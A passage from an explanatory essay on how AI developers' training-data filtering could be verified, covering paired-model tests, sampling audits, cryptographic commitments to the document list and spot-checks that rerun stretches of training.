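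Removal rates don't show whether a filter worked. To test that, a developer could train two models, one with the filter and one without, and publish the difference in their scores. O'Brien and colleagues' filter added less than 1% to the computation needed to train a model, but training a second full-sized model would roughly double it. A developer could more realistically train small pairs at several sizes, with the same filter as its main model, and report whether the effect grows or shrinks with size. It could publish the scores without releasing an unfiltered model. The public would still have to trust that the developer had not chosen a flattering test.

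An auditor with access to the data could remove much of the need for trust. If 4% of the final training data were toxic, a random sample of 4,000 documents, the size of the Chinese inspection, would show this to within about 0.6 percentage points. Luo and colleagues' estimates of the share of toxic text, based on what their small models generated, were two to three points off. The auditor could also read the filter's settings and rerun it on a sample, without publishing either.

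The auditor would also need to see the removed documents, which the developer may have deleted and in some cases can't legally keep. Sampling documents while the filter is running would solve part of this problem. An audit's reliability also depends on who chooses and pays the auditor, and on whether the developer shows the auditor all the data. The AI Office's new whistleblower tool, which Mätzler mentions, could help expose withheld data, since employees would know about a dataset the auditor never saw.

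Cryptography could make it harder to hide such a dataset. Before training, the developer computes a hash of each document, a short code that changes completely if even one character changes. It sorts these codes, repeatedly combines them in pairs until one code remains, and publishes that code. Any later change to the list would change the final code. To prove that a document is on the list, the developer reveals only the codes along one path, about 32 of them for 3 billion documents. To prove that a document is absent, it shows the two neighbouring codes that the document's code would fall between.

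This proves what was on a list, but not that the model trained on the listed data and nothing else. To check that, the developer would save copies of the model throughout training, and a verifier would rerun randomly chosen stretches and compare the results. If the developer had used hidden data in 1% of the stretches, rerunning 300 of them would detect this about 95% of the time. The verifier would need powerful hardware and access to the data for those stretches, and would have to allow for small differences between runs on different processors. Proofs that reveal nothing about the data exist in principle, but still require far too much computation for large models.

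Even with a perfect proof that a page was absent, a developer could have trained on nearly the same text, because changing one comma changes a document's hash. The proof also wouldn't show why the page was absent. To show that, the developer would have to commit to the filter in the same way and let the verifier rerun it on the original crawl, which would again require an auditor.
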